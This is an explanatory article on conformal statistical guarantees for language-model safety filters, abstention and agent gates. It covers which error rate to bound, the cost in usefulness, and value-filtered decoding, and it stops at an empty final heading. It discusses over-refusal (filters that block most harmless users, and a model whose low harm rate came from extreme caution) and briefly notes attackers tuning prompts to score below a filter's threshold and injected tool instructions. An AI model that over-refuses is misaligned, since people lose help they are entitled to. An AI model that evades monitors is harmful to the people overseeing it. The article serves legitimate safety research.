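# Statistical guarantees on language-model safety filters and what they cost in usefulness

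## What does a conformal guarantee on a filter promise, and how is the threshold set?

A safety filter checks a language model's inputs or outputs and decides whether to intervene. It may refuse a request, replace an answer with "I don't know", or cut sentences from a reply. Filters let some harmful or false material through and interfere with some material that was fine. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, can cap the rate of one of these errors. The operator chooses an error rate, and a short calculation on labelled examples gives a filter setting that keeps the error below that rate on average.

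The calculation requires no assumptions about how the language model works or how good the detector is. This makes the method attractive for systems whose behaviour nobody can derive from first principles, but it also means the bound holds even when the detector is useless.

### Three filters, one comparison

To refuse harmful requests, an operator can put a detector in front of a chatbot that gives every incoming prompt a score between 0 and 1. A request for working ransomware might get 0.97, and a question about how to kill a Python process might get 0.40. The filter refuses any prompt that scores above a threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, built a similar filter for toxic comments on Wikipedia talk pages. They set the threshold so that the filter was guaranteed in advance to flag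 at most 10% of non-toxic comments. When they tested it, it caught 70% of the toxic ones, a rate the method did not guarantee.

Abstention works on the model's own doubt. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, sample several answers to the same question and count how many of the others agree with the one the model would give. That count is the score. If it falls below the threshold, the model says "I don't know". (A model that is consistently wrong agrees with itself perfectly, and the authors concede that their score cannot catch this.)

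In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) use claim deletion, which breaks a reply into claims, scores each one for confidence, and deletes those below the threshold. One of their examples is the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born. The full answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, so a reply that has the right state but the wrong town becomes correct once the town is deleted. Deleting every claim would also leave a reply with no errors.

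Each filter compares a score with a threshold. The threshold the operator deploys is called the setpoint. For a refusal filter, it fixes the operating point, which consists of the miss rate (the share of harmful items the filter lets through) and the false refusal rate (the share of harmless items it blocks). Moving the setpoint lowers one rate and raises the other. The choice of which rate to bound has large consequences. The worked example below bounds the false refusal rate because that makes the arithmetic easiest to follow.

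### Split conformal calibration

Split conformal prediction, the standard method, sets the threshold using data the detector was not trained on. If the operator wants to refuse at most 5% of harmless prompts, the level, written α, is 0.05.

1. Freeze the detector.
2. Collect a calibration set, meaning held-out labelled examples that serve only to set the threshold. Here it consists of n = 99 harmless prompts. Score each of them.
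3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With these numbers k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.
4. Make the 95th smallest score the setpoint, and refuse any new prompt that scores higher.

Four of the 99 calibration prompts, or about 4.04%, lie above the threshold. That is slightly less than the 5% the operator asked for, and the margin makes the guarantee exact for a finite sample.

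The guarantee follows from a counting argument. Adding one new harmless prompt to the 99 gives 100 scores. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that the new one could swap places with any calibration example without changing their joint distribution, and no scores are tied, the new prompt is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The filter refuses it only if at least 95 calibration scores are lower than its own, which puts it 96th to 100th counting up from the lowest, so the chance of refusal is five in 100, or 5%. Exchangeability holds for independent draws from one unchanging stream of traffic, but it may not hold when there are new attacks or new users.

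The guarantee holds even if the detector is poor, but tied scores can push the error rate further below α, the level the operator chose. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the error rate can fall short of α by at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new score ties with another. Scores tie often when a detector has only four severity levels, so its error rate may be well below α, and the operator then gets less filtering than α would permit.

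Claim deletion needs one extra step, because a reply contains many claims and the guarantee concerns the whole reply. For each calibration reply, Mohri and Hashimoto find the lowest threshold such that all remaining claims are true at that threshold and at every higher one. They then sort these safe thresholds and take the k-th smallest, as above. With probability at least 1 − α, a new reply filtered at this threshold contains no false claims.

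### Conformal risk control

Split conformal prediction handles errors that either happen or don't. Many errors come in degrees: a reply might keep one false claim out of twenty, or ten. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any bounded loss, where a loss is a number that says how badly the filter did on one example. Scale it to run from 0 to 1, and let λ be the threshold, oriented so that a higher λ means less of the error in question. Conformal risk control (CRC) picks the smallest λ for which

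(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i. The expected loss on a new example is then at most α.

The smallest passing λ is also the most useful. It catches the most harm in a refusal filter with a cap on false refusals, and it leaves the fewest questions unanswered in an abstaining model with a cap on wrong answers. If no threshold passes, which happens when the calibration set is too small for the level, the rule uses the most cautious value of λ, which in the refusal example blocks nothing.

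For each of the 99 harmless prompts, the loss is 1 if the filter refuses it and 0 if it doesn't. Four refusals give (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05, which passes, and five give 0.06, which fails. So the rule allows at most four refusals, as before. The two methods give the same result whenever the loss is always 0 or 1.

The added 1 stands in for the future example's loss, at its worst possible value. To see why this is enough, suppose an operator could see all n + 1 losses, including the future one, and chose the smallest threshold λ′ at which their average is at most α. By exchangeability, the future example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ is that average. The real operator uses 1 in place of the missing loss, so the real threshold is never below λ′. As long as the loss cannot rise when λ rises, the loss at the real threshold is no larger than at λ′, so the expected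 loss is still at most α.

The proof requires that last condition, which is called monotonicity. Abstention satisfies it if the loss counts wrong answers across all questions, since a stricter threshold can turn a wrong answer into an "I don't know" but never the reverse. Claim deletion satisfies it if the loss counts the false claims left in a reply, because raising the threshold can only remove claims, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes.

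Selective risk, the error rate among the questions the model answers, does not satisfy this condition because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets two wrong, a selective risk of 20%. If a stricter threshold drops five of the correct answers, two of the remaining five are wrong and the selective risk doubles to 40%. For losses that can rise in this way, *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos et al.) proves that the expected loss under the CRC rule can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the operator chose.

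There are repairs. One replaces the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, which restores the guarantee but wastes a lot if the loss is far from monotone. Another comes from Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, who shows that what really matters is stability, meaning how much the risk changes when one example enters or leaves the calibration set. For selective risk he takes the smallest threshold at which the calibration examples meet the level. He then bounds the error among answered questions by

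α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which the threshold moves when one example drops out. With n = 99, α = 0.05 and an average K of 1, the bound is 6.9% instead of 5%. With an average K of 5 it is 14.5%. A model that ranks its own answers sensibly should have a small K, so the price depends on the quality of the score after all.

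When the loss is monotone, the CRC bound is nearly tight. If the losses are also independent and vary smoothly enough, the expected loss is within 2/(n + 1) of α. In a question-answering test with 2,500 calibration questions, the *Conformal Risk Control* paper set α at 0.3 for a loss based on word overlap with the reference answers. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 0.2996, with a standard deviation of 0.015.

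### One calibration set is not the average

That standard deviation matters because the 5% in the refusal example is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In practice the operator draws only one, and the resulting rate can be above or below 5%.

When the scores are continuous and the examples independent, theory gives the distribution of the realised false refusal rate, which is the rate the deployed filter would show on unlimited harmless traffic. For the 99 prompts, this is a Beta(5, 95) distribution with mean 5%, variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2) and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets yield a filter that refuses more than 5% of harmless prompts, and nearly one in ten yields a filter that refuses more than 8%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee controls only the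 mean of this distribution, while the tail determines how often calibration produces a much higher rate. With 999 prompts, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

Testing the finished filter adds further noise to the measured refusal rate. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact distribution for a finite batch, which is Beta-Binomial. For 100 fresh harmless prompts, it gives an average of five refusals with a standard deviation of about three, so eight refusals would not indicate a bug.

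### Guarantees with high probability

An operator who wants more than a guarantee on the average error rate can also specify a failure probability δ. The guarantee is then that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the filter's true error rate is at most α. One method that provides this is called risk-controlling prediction sets. It computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate at every threshold, then picks the most useful threshold for which that bound and the bounds at all stricter thresholds are below α.

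For yes-or-no errors a natural choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use to certify filters against missed attacks. With k errors among m examples, it is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, m − k) distribution. Applied to the 99 harmless prompts with δ = 0.05, it gives the last column here:

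| Refusals among the 99 | Average realised false refusal rate | Chance that the realised rate exceeds 5% | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 3% | 12% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 4% | 26% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 5% | 44% | 9.0% |

CRC stops at the bottom row, which permits four refusals. With the same data and the same α, the high-probability rule stops at one, because two already push the upper bound past 5%. This lowers the average false refusal rate to 2%, but it also raises the threshold, so the filter misses more harmful prompts.

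The gap narrows slowly with more data, because the safety margin of high-probability methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and that of CRC in proportion to 1/n. An average guarantee can be converted into a high-probability one, but the resulting bound is much looser. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that Markov's inequality turns an average of α into a bound of α/δ that holds with probability 1 − δ. For α = δ = 0.05, that bound is 100%. They lower it to about 2.72 times α, or 13.6%, by splitting the calibration data into ⌈ln(1/δ)⌉ parts, three in this case, and keeping the strictest of the resulting thresholds.

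Learn then Test is a more general method that does not require monotonicity. It certifies a candidate setting of the filter by rejecting the hypothesis that the setting's error rate exceeds α. It computes a p-value for each candidate from the calibration set, and corrects for multiple testing to keep the chance of even one false certification below δ. The guarantee covers every certified setting, so the operator can deploy the most useful one. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) use the method in *Conformal Language Modeling* to tune three thresholds at once. They note that if no setting is certified, the operator must give up on the task or fall back on a trivial solution.

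Learn then Test also covers filters that have no adjustable threshold. Jawad and colleagues observe that many deployed guardrails return only a verdict of block or allow, and that many hosted models do not reveal the probabilities that could be used to build a score. In one of their two procedures, they write a pool of candidate system prompts for the judging model and test each against a cap on missed attacks, using δ divided by the number of candidates as the p-value cutoff. When there are few labelled attacks, this division limits how large the pool can be. With 99 labelled attacks and α = δ = 0.05, a candidate that misses none has a p-value of 0.0062, which barely passes in a pool of eight, where the cutoff is 0.00625, and fails in a pool of nine.

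High-probability guarantees generally need independent examples, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. The choice between the average and high-probability forms depends mostly on how often the operator calibrates. If an operator recalibrates every week on fresh data, lucky and unlucky draws roughly cancel out, and the average form is probably good enough. An operator who calibrates once and deploys for a year relies on a single draw, and so has more reason to accept the drawbacks of the high-probability form.

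### What neither form covers

Both forms bound the error rate over all traffic, not the chance of error for a particular prompt or kind of user. Suppose questions from nurses about drug doses make up 5% of a chatbot's harmless traffic, and the filter refuses all of them but no other harmless prompts. Its false refusal rate is 5%, so a guarantee of at most 5% holds even though nurses never get an answer to these questions. Angelopoulos and Bates note more generally that the bound can hold even if all the errors happen in one group. Calibrating separately for each group fixes this for groups that the operator can identify in advance, but each group needs its own calibration set.

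No amount of data can extend the guarantee to every individual input. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove in their textbook that when inputs vary continuously, a method that meets the required level for each possible input, under every possible distribution, can do no better than one that ignores its data and answers at random. For a refusal filter, the analogue would be refusing any given prompt, harmful or harmless, with a probability of at most 5%.

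The guarantee also covers only the error that the loss measures. If a random number generator replaced the detector in the 99-prompt example, calibration would work as before, and the filter would refuse 5% of harmless prompts on average, as guaranteed. But it would also refuse only 5% of harmful prompts and miss the other 95%. Calibrating the same random scores on harmful prompts instead, to cap the miss rate at 5%, would make the filter block 95% of all prompts, including harmless ones.

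## Which error should the guarantee bound?

The filter with random scores missed 95% of harm or blocked 95% of all prompts, depending only on which error the calibration bounded. A real detector makes this difference smaller but doesn't eliminate it, so an operator has to choose which error to bound before choosing α. There are at least five candidates.

### Five error rates, and how to satisfy each without a detector

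Let π be the prevalence (the share of traffic that is harmful), m the miss rate, and f the false refusal rate. Suppose 500 of 100,000 messages are harmful, so π is 0.5%. A filter catches 400 of the 500 harmful messages and blocks 1,990 of the 99,500 harmless ones.

| Error rate | Formula | In the example | Worthless policy that meets a bound of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | m = P(let through, given harmful) | 20% | Block everything |
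| False refusal rate | f = P(blocked, given harmless) | 2% | Block nothing |
| Joint rate (harmful and let through, as a share of all traffic) | πm | 0.1% | Block nothing if π ≤ α; otherwise block at random with probability 1 − α/π |
| Selective risk (harmful share of what gets through) | πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)) | 0.1% | Block nothing if π ≤ α; otherwise block everything |
| Harmless share of what the filter blocks | (1 − π)f / ((1 − π)f + π(1 − m)) | 83% | Block nothing |

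One filter can therefore have an error rate of 0.1% or 83%, depending on the definition. For a model that abstains, wrong answers replace harmful items, and the base risk μ (the error rate when the model never abstains) replaces π.

A filter that blocks at random can also meet a bound of α on either of the two rates at the top of the table. Blocking a share α of all traffic gives a false refusal rate of α, and blocking a share 1 − α gives a miss rate of α.

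The last two rates become 0/0 when the filter lets nothing through or blocks nothing. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) count 0/0 as zero for a similar pair of rates. Under that convention, a filter that never decides anything satisfies the guarantee. Treating the ratio as undefined hardly helps, because an operator can block only one obviously harmful request, and then no blocked item is harmless.

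Rava and Gang also explain why one error rate can be small while another is large. If 90% of the prompts in a test set are attacks and the filter blocks every prompt, only 10% of the blocked prompts are harmless, but the false refusal rate is 100%.

### Bounds that a switched-off filter can meet

A bound on the joint rate is the easiest to satisfy by accident. If 0.5% of traffic is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing has a joint rate of 0.5%, which meets a 1% bound. A calibration set of 999 messages would contain about five harmful ones, so with nothing blocked, conformal risk control computes (5 + 1)/1,000 = 0.6%, which also passes. Because the method selects the least restrictive threshold that passes, it would select one that blocks nothing.

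When harm is more common than α, the filter has to stop some cases, but it can still meet the bound without telling harmful from harmless. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that stop an AI agent before a dangerous action. It proves that if a gate receives the same scores in a harmful case and a matching harmless one, and harmful cases have probability p, then keeping the joint rate at or below α requires stopping the harmless case with probability at least 1 − α/p. With p = 20% and α = 5%, the gate stops at least three in four harmless cases.

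The joint rate is also easy to misread. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate a phone, with a loss of 1 whenever the gate lets the agent carry out a harmful action. The paper explains a level of 0.01 as meaning that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But the formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the gate stops. If the gate lets a quarter of proposals through, a joint rate of 1% means that 4% of the executed actions are harmful.

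Feng and colleagues point out that a system can easily reach a near-zero harm rate by suppressing execution. On their 150 harmful tasks, GPT-5 with no added gate had a harm rate of 0.40% but scored 37.5% on their measure of goal achievement. They attribute this to extreme caution or to runs that ended too early. GPT-5 would have met a 1% cap on that harm rate without a gate.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical question-answering models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The joint error rate, meaning the share of all questions answered wrongly, is 0.05% for the first model and 8% for the second, even though the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most sure of. They note that withholding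 answers at random lowers the joint rate without improving any decision. If the second model withheld a random half of its answers, its joint rate would fall from 8% to 4%, but one in ten of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

Selective risk isn't open to that trick. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, define it as expected wrong answers given divided by expected answers given. They use the fact that this ratio is at most α exactly when

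E[(E − α)S] ≤ 0,

where E is 1 for a wrong answer and S is 1 if the model gives the answer. Each wrong answer adds 1 − α to the total and each correct one subtracts α. At α = 5% it takes 19 correct answers to offset one wrong one, and random silence removes both kinds in proportion.

The drawback is the lack of monotonicity described in the previous section. Wang and colleagues construct an example with independent data in which an earlier calibration rule misses its own target for this reason. A small overshoot in the average loss also becomes a larger one in selective risk. If the average loss exceeds zero by β and the model answers a share r of questions, selective risk exceeds α by β/r, so an overshoot of half a percentage point becomes five points when the model answers one question in ten.

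Selective risk suits an abstaining model, whose users see only the answers. It suits a refusal filter less well, because when harm is rare, the harmful share of what gets through is tiny whatever the filter does. The remaining options are the miss rate and the false refusal rate. Neither depends on how common harm is, and a filter that satisfies one simply by refusing or allowing everything has the worst possible value of the other.

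### Neyman–Pearson classification

Bounding one of these errors and minimising the other is an old idea in statistics. It goes back to the theory of hypothesis testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed around 1930. For a refusal filter the problem takes one of two forms:

minimise m subject to f ≤ α, or minimise f subject to m ≤ α.

*Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (Rigollet and Tong, 2011) motivates the approach with the example of tumours, where missing a malignant one has far more severe consequences than flagging a benign one. An ordinary classifier minimises the sum of the two error rates, each weighted by how common its class is. So if 0.1% of prompts are harmful, a classifier that calls every prompt harmless is 99.9% accurate.

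The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the filter that misses the fewest harmful prompts while refusing at most a fraction α of harmless ones. This filter blocks an input x when the likelihood ratio L(x), the probability density of x among harmful prompts divided by its density among harmless ones, exceeds a cutoff k. The cutoff is set so that the false-refusal rate equals α. If many inputs tie at exactly k, the filter blocks those inputs at random, with a probability chosen to bring the rate up to α.

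Nobody knows these densities for text, so the detector's score has to stand in for L. Rava and Gang observe that any strictly increasing transformation of the likelihood ratio leads to the same decisions once the thresholds are adjusted. The score therefore only needs to rank prompts in the same order as L, even if it estimates probabilities poorly.

The bound also has to hold beyond the calibration data. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each. Scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 in the protected class and 2 in the other class. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of the protected points in the data were misclassified. Only about half the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5% on that class, and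 choosing the threshold by cross-validation did no better.

Their remedy is in effect the high-probability rule with the Clopper–Pearson bound from the previous section. It works for either class because the labels are interchangeable.

### What each bound costs

The same two normal distributions show the tradeoff in each choice. Let harmless scores have mean 0 and harmful scores mean d, both with standard deviation 1, so that d measures how well the detector separates them. The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Here it equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

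A false refusal rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33, because 1% of a standard normal distribution lies above that point. At that threshold, the filter catches a fraction Φ(d − 2.33) of harmful prompts. A miss rate of 1% instead requires a threshold of d − 2.33, at which the filter blocks a fraction Φ(2.33 − d) of harmless prompts.

| Separation d | AUC | Harm caught with false refusals at 1% | Harmless traffic blocked with misses at 1% |
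|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 5% |

Many teams would ship a detector with an AUC of 0.92. At a 1% level, a filter built on it lets most harm through if the guarantee bounds false refusals, or refuses most legitimate users if the guarantee bounds missed harm. At 5%, the filter catches 64% of harm in the first case and blocks 36% of harmless traffic in the second. These are best cases because they assume that the operator knows both distributions exactly. Calibrating on a finite set requires a safety margin, which makes both results worse.

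Real scores show the same dependence on the detector, even though they aren't normally distributed. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,000 legitimate emails to calibrate three language models as phishing and spam filters, with a 1% bound on the share of legitimate emails each could flag. All three stayed within the bound on the main test set. BERT, a small model they had fine-tuned for the task, caught 99.5% of the bad emails, while Claude Sonnet 4 caught 87.5% and GPT-4o caught 56.4%.

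GPT-4o did poorly partly because it returned only ten distinct scores. No threshold flagged close to 1% of legitimate email, and the one set by calibration flagged just 0.1%. Bista and colleagues would reject this scorer for the job, even though its guarantee held.

### The case for each choice

The argument for bounding misses is that they can do serious and permanent damage. Jawad and colleagues cap the miss rate in their certified prompt search because a missed malicious request can expose the underlying system to an attack, whereas a blocked harmless one mainly reduces usability. For phone agents, Feng and colleagues list unintended money transfers and the disclosure of private messages among the possible harms. A leaked password can't be made secret again, whereas a user who is wrongly refused can often rephrase the request or look elsewhere.

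A bound on misses also matches what people usually want from a safety guarantee. If a company tells a regulator that its filter refuses at most 1% of harmless prompts, the regulator still doesn't know what share of harmful prompts gets through.

The main argument for bounding false refusals is that the calibration data is easy to collect, because the set needs only harmless examples and nearly all traffic is harmless. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) takes the same approach to false statements, bounding false alarms with a calibration set made up only of prompts that produce no hallucination. By contrast, if 0.1% of messages are harmful, collecting 99 harmful ones from live traffic means labelling about 99,000 messages. Operators therefore tend to write or buy attacks instead, and these are probably not exchangeable with the attacks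 that will arrive next month.

Attackers also adapt to the filter. Bista and colleagues state that attacks on the harmful inputs change how many the filter detects, not the rate at which it flags legitimate ones. A broader argument, which they don't make, seems to follow. An attacker who learns the threshold will write prompts that score below it, which breaks exchangeability in the class that a miss bound relies on. People making legitimate requests have no reason to do anything similar. A false refusal bound therefore rests on a more credible assumption, although it bounds the less alarming error.

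A guarantee on how often the filter flags harmless traffic is more credible, but it can still fail. Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed-legitimate examples are not a random sample, because they come from items that an earlier filter cleared or a reviewer checked, and that an attacker could poison the calibration pool. Harmless traffic also differs from place to place. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one pool of harmless chatbot prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. The error rate on harmful traffic can shift much further, since a new jailbreak can raise the miss rate from 1% to nearly 100% overnight.

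### How prevalence changes the answer

A filter that detects 90% of harmful prompts and refuses 1% of harmless ones is better than anything in the table above until d is close to 4. If 0.1% of a million prompts are harmful, this filter catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the blocked prompts are harmful.

| Harmful share of traffic | Joint rate | Selective risk | Harmful share of blocked items |
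|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.9% |

The filter is the same in every row. The operator would have to cut the false refusal rate to about 0.09% for half of the filter's blocks to be correct at a prevalence of 0.1%, with detection still at 90%.

A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the company's detection of mental health emergencies to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Psychologists call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy.

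Benchmarks can hide the problem by including too many harmful cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can foresee unethical actions before they happen, corrects for this by reporting results at a prevalence of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that just meets both thresholds flags about 2.8% of harmless cases. At a prevalence of 0.1%, fewer than 3% of that monitor's flags would be right.

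Whether this matters depends on what happens after a block. If the filter only declines to answer, a harmless user cares about their own chance of refusal, which is f, and not about who else the filter blocked. If each block goes to a human reviewer or counts towards a ban, the operator cares mainly about the share of blocked items that are harmless. Bista and colleagues give the example of a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. At a false positive rate of 1%, analysts receive about 500 legitimate emails a day, and at 1.5% they receive about 750.

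The choice between the two bounds also depends on prevalence. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, moving the detector with d = 2 from the 1% false refusal bound to the 1% miss bound catches about 620 more harmful messages and blocks about 617,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 for each extra catch. The miss bound is then better than the false refusal bound only if a miss is at least 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. At a prevalence of 10%, a miss would have to be at least nine times as bad.

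A ratio of 1,000 is easy to accept for help with a biological weapon, but not for rude jokes. This favours bounding misses on narrow streams of traffic where serious harm is fairly common, and bounding false refusals for a general chatbot whose filter covers many mild harms. In either case the operator should measure and publish the other error rate, because the guarantee doesn't limit it. A filter can bound both errors at once if it may leave some cases undecided, as in Rava and Gang's method, but someone then has to deal with those cases.

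### Messages, conversations or users

Every rate so far depends on whether it is counted per user, per message or per some other unit. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. Suppose an operator wanted a joint rate of at most 0.1% for undetected signs of suicide risk. The bound would hold per message even with the detector switched off, because only 0.05% of messages contain such signs, but meeting it per user would require the detector to find at least a third of the cases.

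The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of messages counted together. If a filter refuses 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, a user who sends 50 of them has an almost 40% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. In practice, wrongful refusals probably cluster, so fewer users get any but some get them constantly.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues avoid this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) by counting whole outputs or conversations. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first step where a safety score drops below the threshold, and the loss is 1 if a safe conversation triggers an alarm. Only the lowest score in each conversation matters, so ordinary calibration works with one number per conversation. The operator can bound missed detections in the same way. The drawback is that 99 calibration examples now means 99 labelled conversations.

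A guarantee against harm by agents can become meaningless if it bounds harmful steps rather than harmful runs. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. A bound on the share of harmful steps counts this leak as one harmful step among many. If the bound is 5%, an agent whose runs last 20 steps can leak data once in nearly every run and stay within it.

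They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent's tool calls may return malicious instructions. A gate calibrated on the share of harmful steps kept that share within its budget, but at three of the four settings shown, harm occurred in as many runs as with no gate (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%). Gates calibrated on whole runs kept the average share of harmful runs within the budget, but at strict budgets they stopped almost every run, especially with Qwen3-14B.

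## Why can a filter with few guaranteed false interventions do almost nothing?

At strict budgets, the agent gates in *G-CARB* kept harm down by stopping almost every run. Limiting false interventions instead can cause the opposite failure, a filter that does almost nothing and gives results indistinguishable from having no filter.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. Their method bounds unnecessary interventions, meaning changes to an output that would have been safe without the filter. The bound held in their tests, and the detector behind it was good. At the strictest level they tried, the filter changed about one response in six on one dataset, but the share of safe responses didn't rise.

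### The value function and the token filter

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Value-filtered decoding intervenes in that draw using a value function V, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the unfiltered model continues from the prompt and the text so far. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues train a similar forecaster in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), and give the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". Those words don't break a rule yet, but the likely continuations do, so V is already low.

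The filter allows a token only if the value after adding it is at least a threshold c. The allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities:

π_c(y) = π(y) · 1{V ≥ c} / Z,

where π(y) is the model's own probability for token y, the indicator 1{V ≥ c} is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for the rest, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. In practice the filter resamples:

1. Draw one token from the model and estimate the value of the text with that token added.
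2. If the value is at least c, keep the token and move on.
3. Otherwise draw more candidates, up to 40 in all, and keep the first that passes.
4. If none passes, fall back on the candidate with the highest value, even though it is below c.

The filter does not change a response that never falls below c. It intervenes unnecessarily when a response that would have ended safely falls below c at any point.

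### The bound when the values are exact

Suppose a model's responses are safe 84% of the time and c is 0.208. Of 1,000 responses, 840 end safe and 160 end unsafe. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so all 160 unsafe responses must fall below 0.208 at some point. If the value moves in small steps, it is almost exactly 0.208 when a response crosses that threshold. By the definition of V, about 20.8% of the responses that cross would still have ended safely. The 160 unsafe responses are the other 79.2%, so about 202 responses cross, and 42 of them would have ended safely. Those 42 are 5% of the 840 safe responses.

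When the value jumps past the line instead, fewer safe responses cross it, so 5% is an upper limit. Einbinder and colleagues prove the general bound on the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs:

α(c) = c/(1 − c) · E[(1 − p)/p | safe],

where p is the probability that the model responds safely to a given prompt, and the average runs over the prompts behind safe responses. If every prompt has p = 0.84, then α = 0.05 gives c of about 0.21, and α = 0.45 gives about 0.70. The prompts needn't all be alike, though. Each prompt appears among the safe responses in proportion to its p, and with that weighting the average works out to (1 − 0.84)/0.84 for any mix of prompts that is safe 84% of the time overall.

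The proof uses the ratio

S = (1 − V)/V · p/(1 − p),

which measures how much more probable the text so far is among unsafe responses to the prompt than among safe ones. S starts at 1. Among safe responses it is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current one. Ville's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 ever reaches a level k to at most 1/k. A value below c corresponds to S above (1 − c)/c · p/(1 − p), and the reciprocal of that level, averaged over prompts, is α(c). Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use the same kind of ratio to decide when to stop an agent that is heading for failure.

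The threshold c depends heavily on how safe the model is. A 5% budget gives a threshold of about 0.05 for a model that is safe half the time, and 0.83 for one that is safe 99% of the time. With the safer model, about five in six interventions would be unnecessary, because it produces so few unsafe responses to catch.

At c = 0.21 the filter acts only when a safe ending has become unlikely. That would still be enough if the values were exact and some token always passed. The filter keeps the value at or above c, and a finished response can only have a value of 0 or 1, so every finished response would have a value of 1 and be safe. This would hold at α = 0.05 or any other level above zero. Einbinder and colleagues don't say this, but it follows from their proof that the value stays at or above c throughout. The low threshold alone therefore can't explain any failure of the filter at strict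 levels.

### Calibration when the values are estimates

Nobody can compute V exactly, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a probe, a small neural network that predicts from the language model's internal activations whether the response will end safely. Errors in the estimate can violate the martingale property, and the formula's guarantee then no longer holds.

They therefore set the threshold c by conformal risk control on a calibration set of safe responses. As in Schirmer and colleagues' conversation monitor, only the lowest estimated value in each response matters, and the loss is 1 if that value is below c. With 860 safe responses and α = 0.05, the rule allows interventions on up to 42 of them, or 4.9%.

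The usual guarantee then holds no matter how bad the probe is, but Einbinder and colleagues acknowledge that a poor probe requires a more lenient threshold, which improves safety less.

### What the filter achieved

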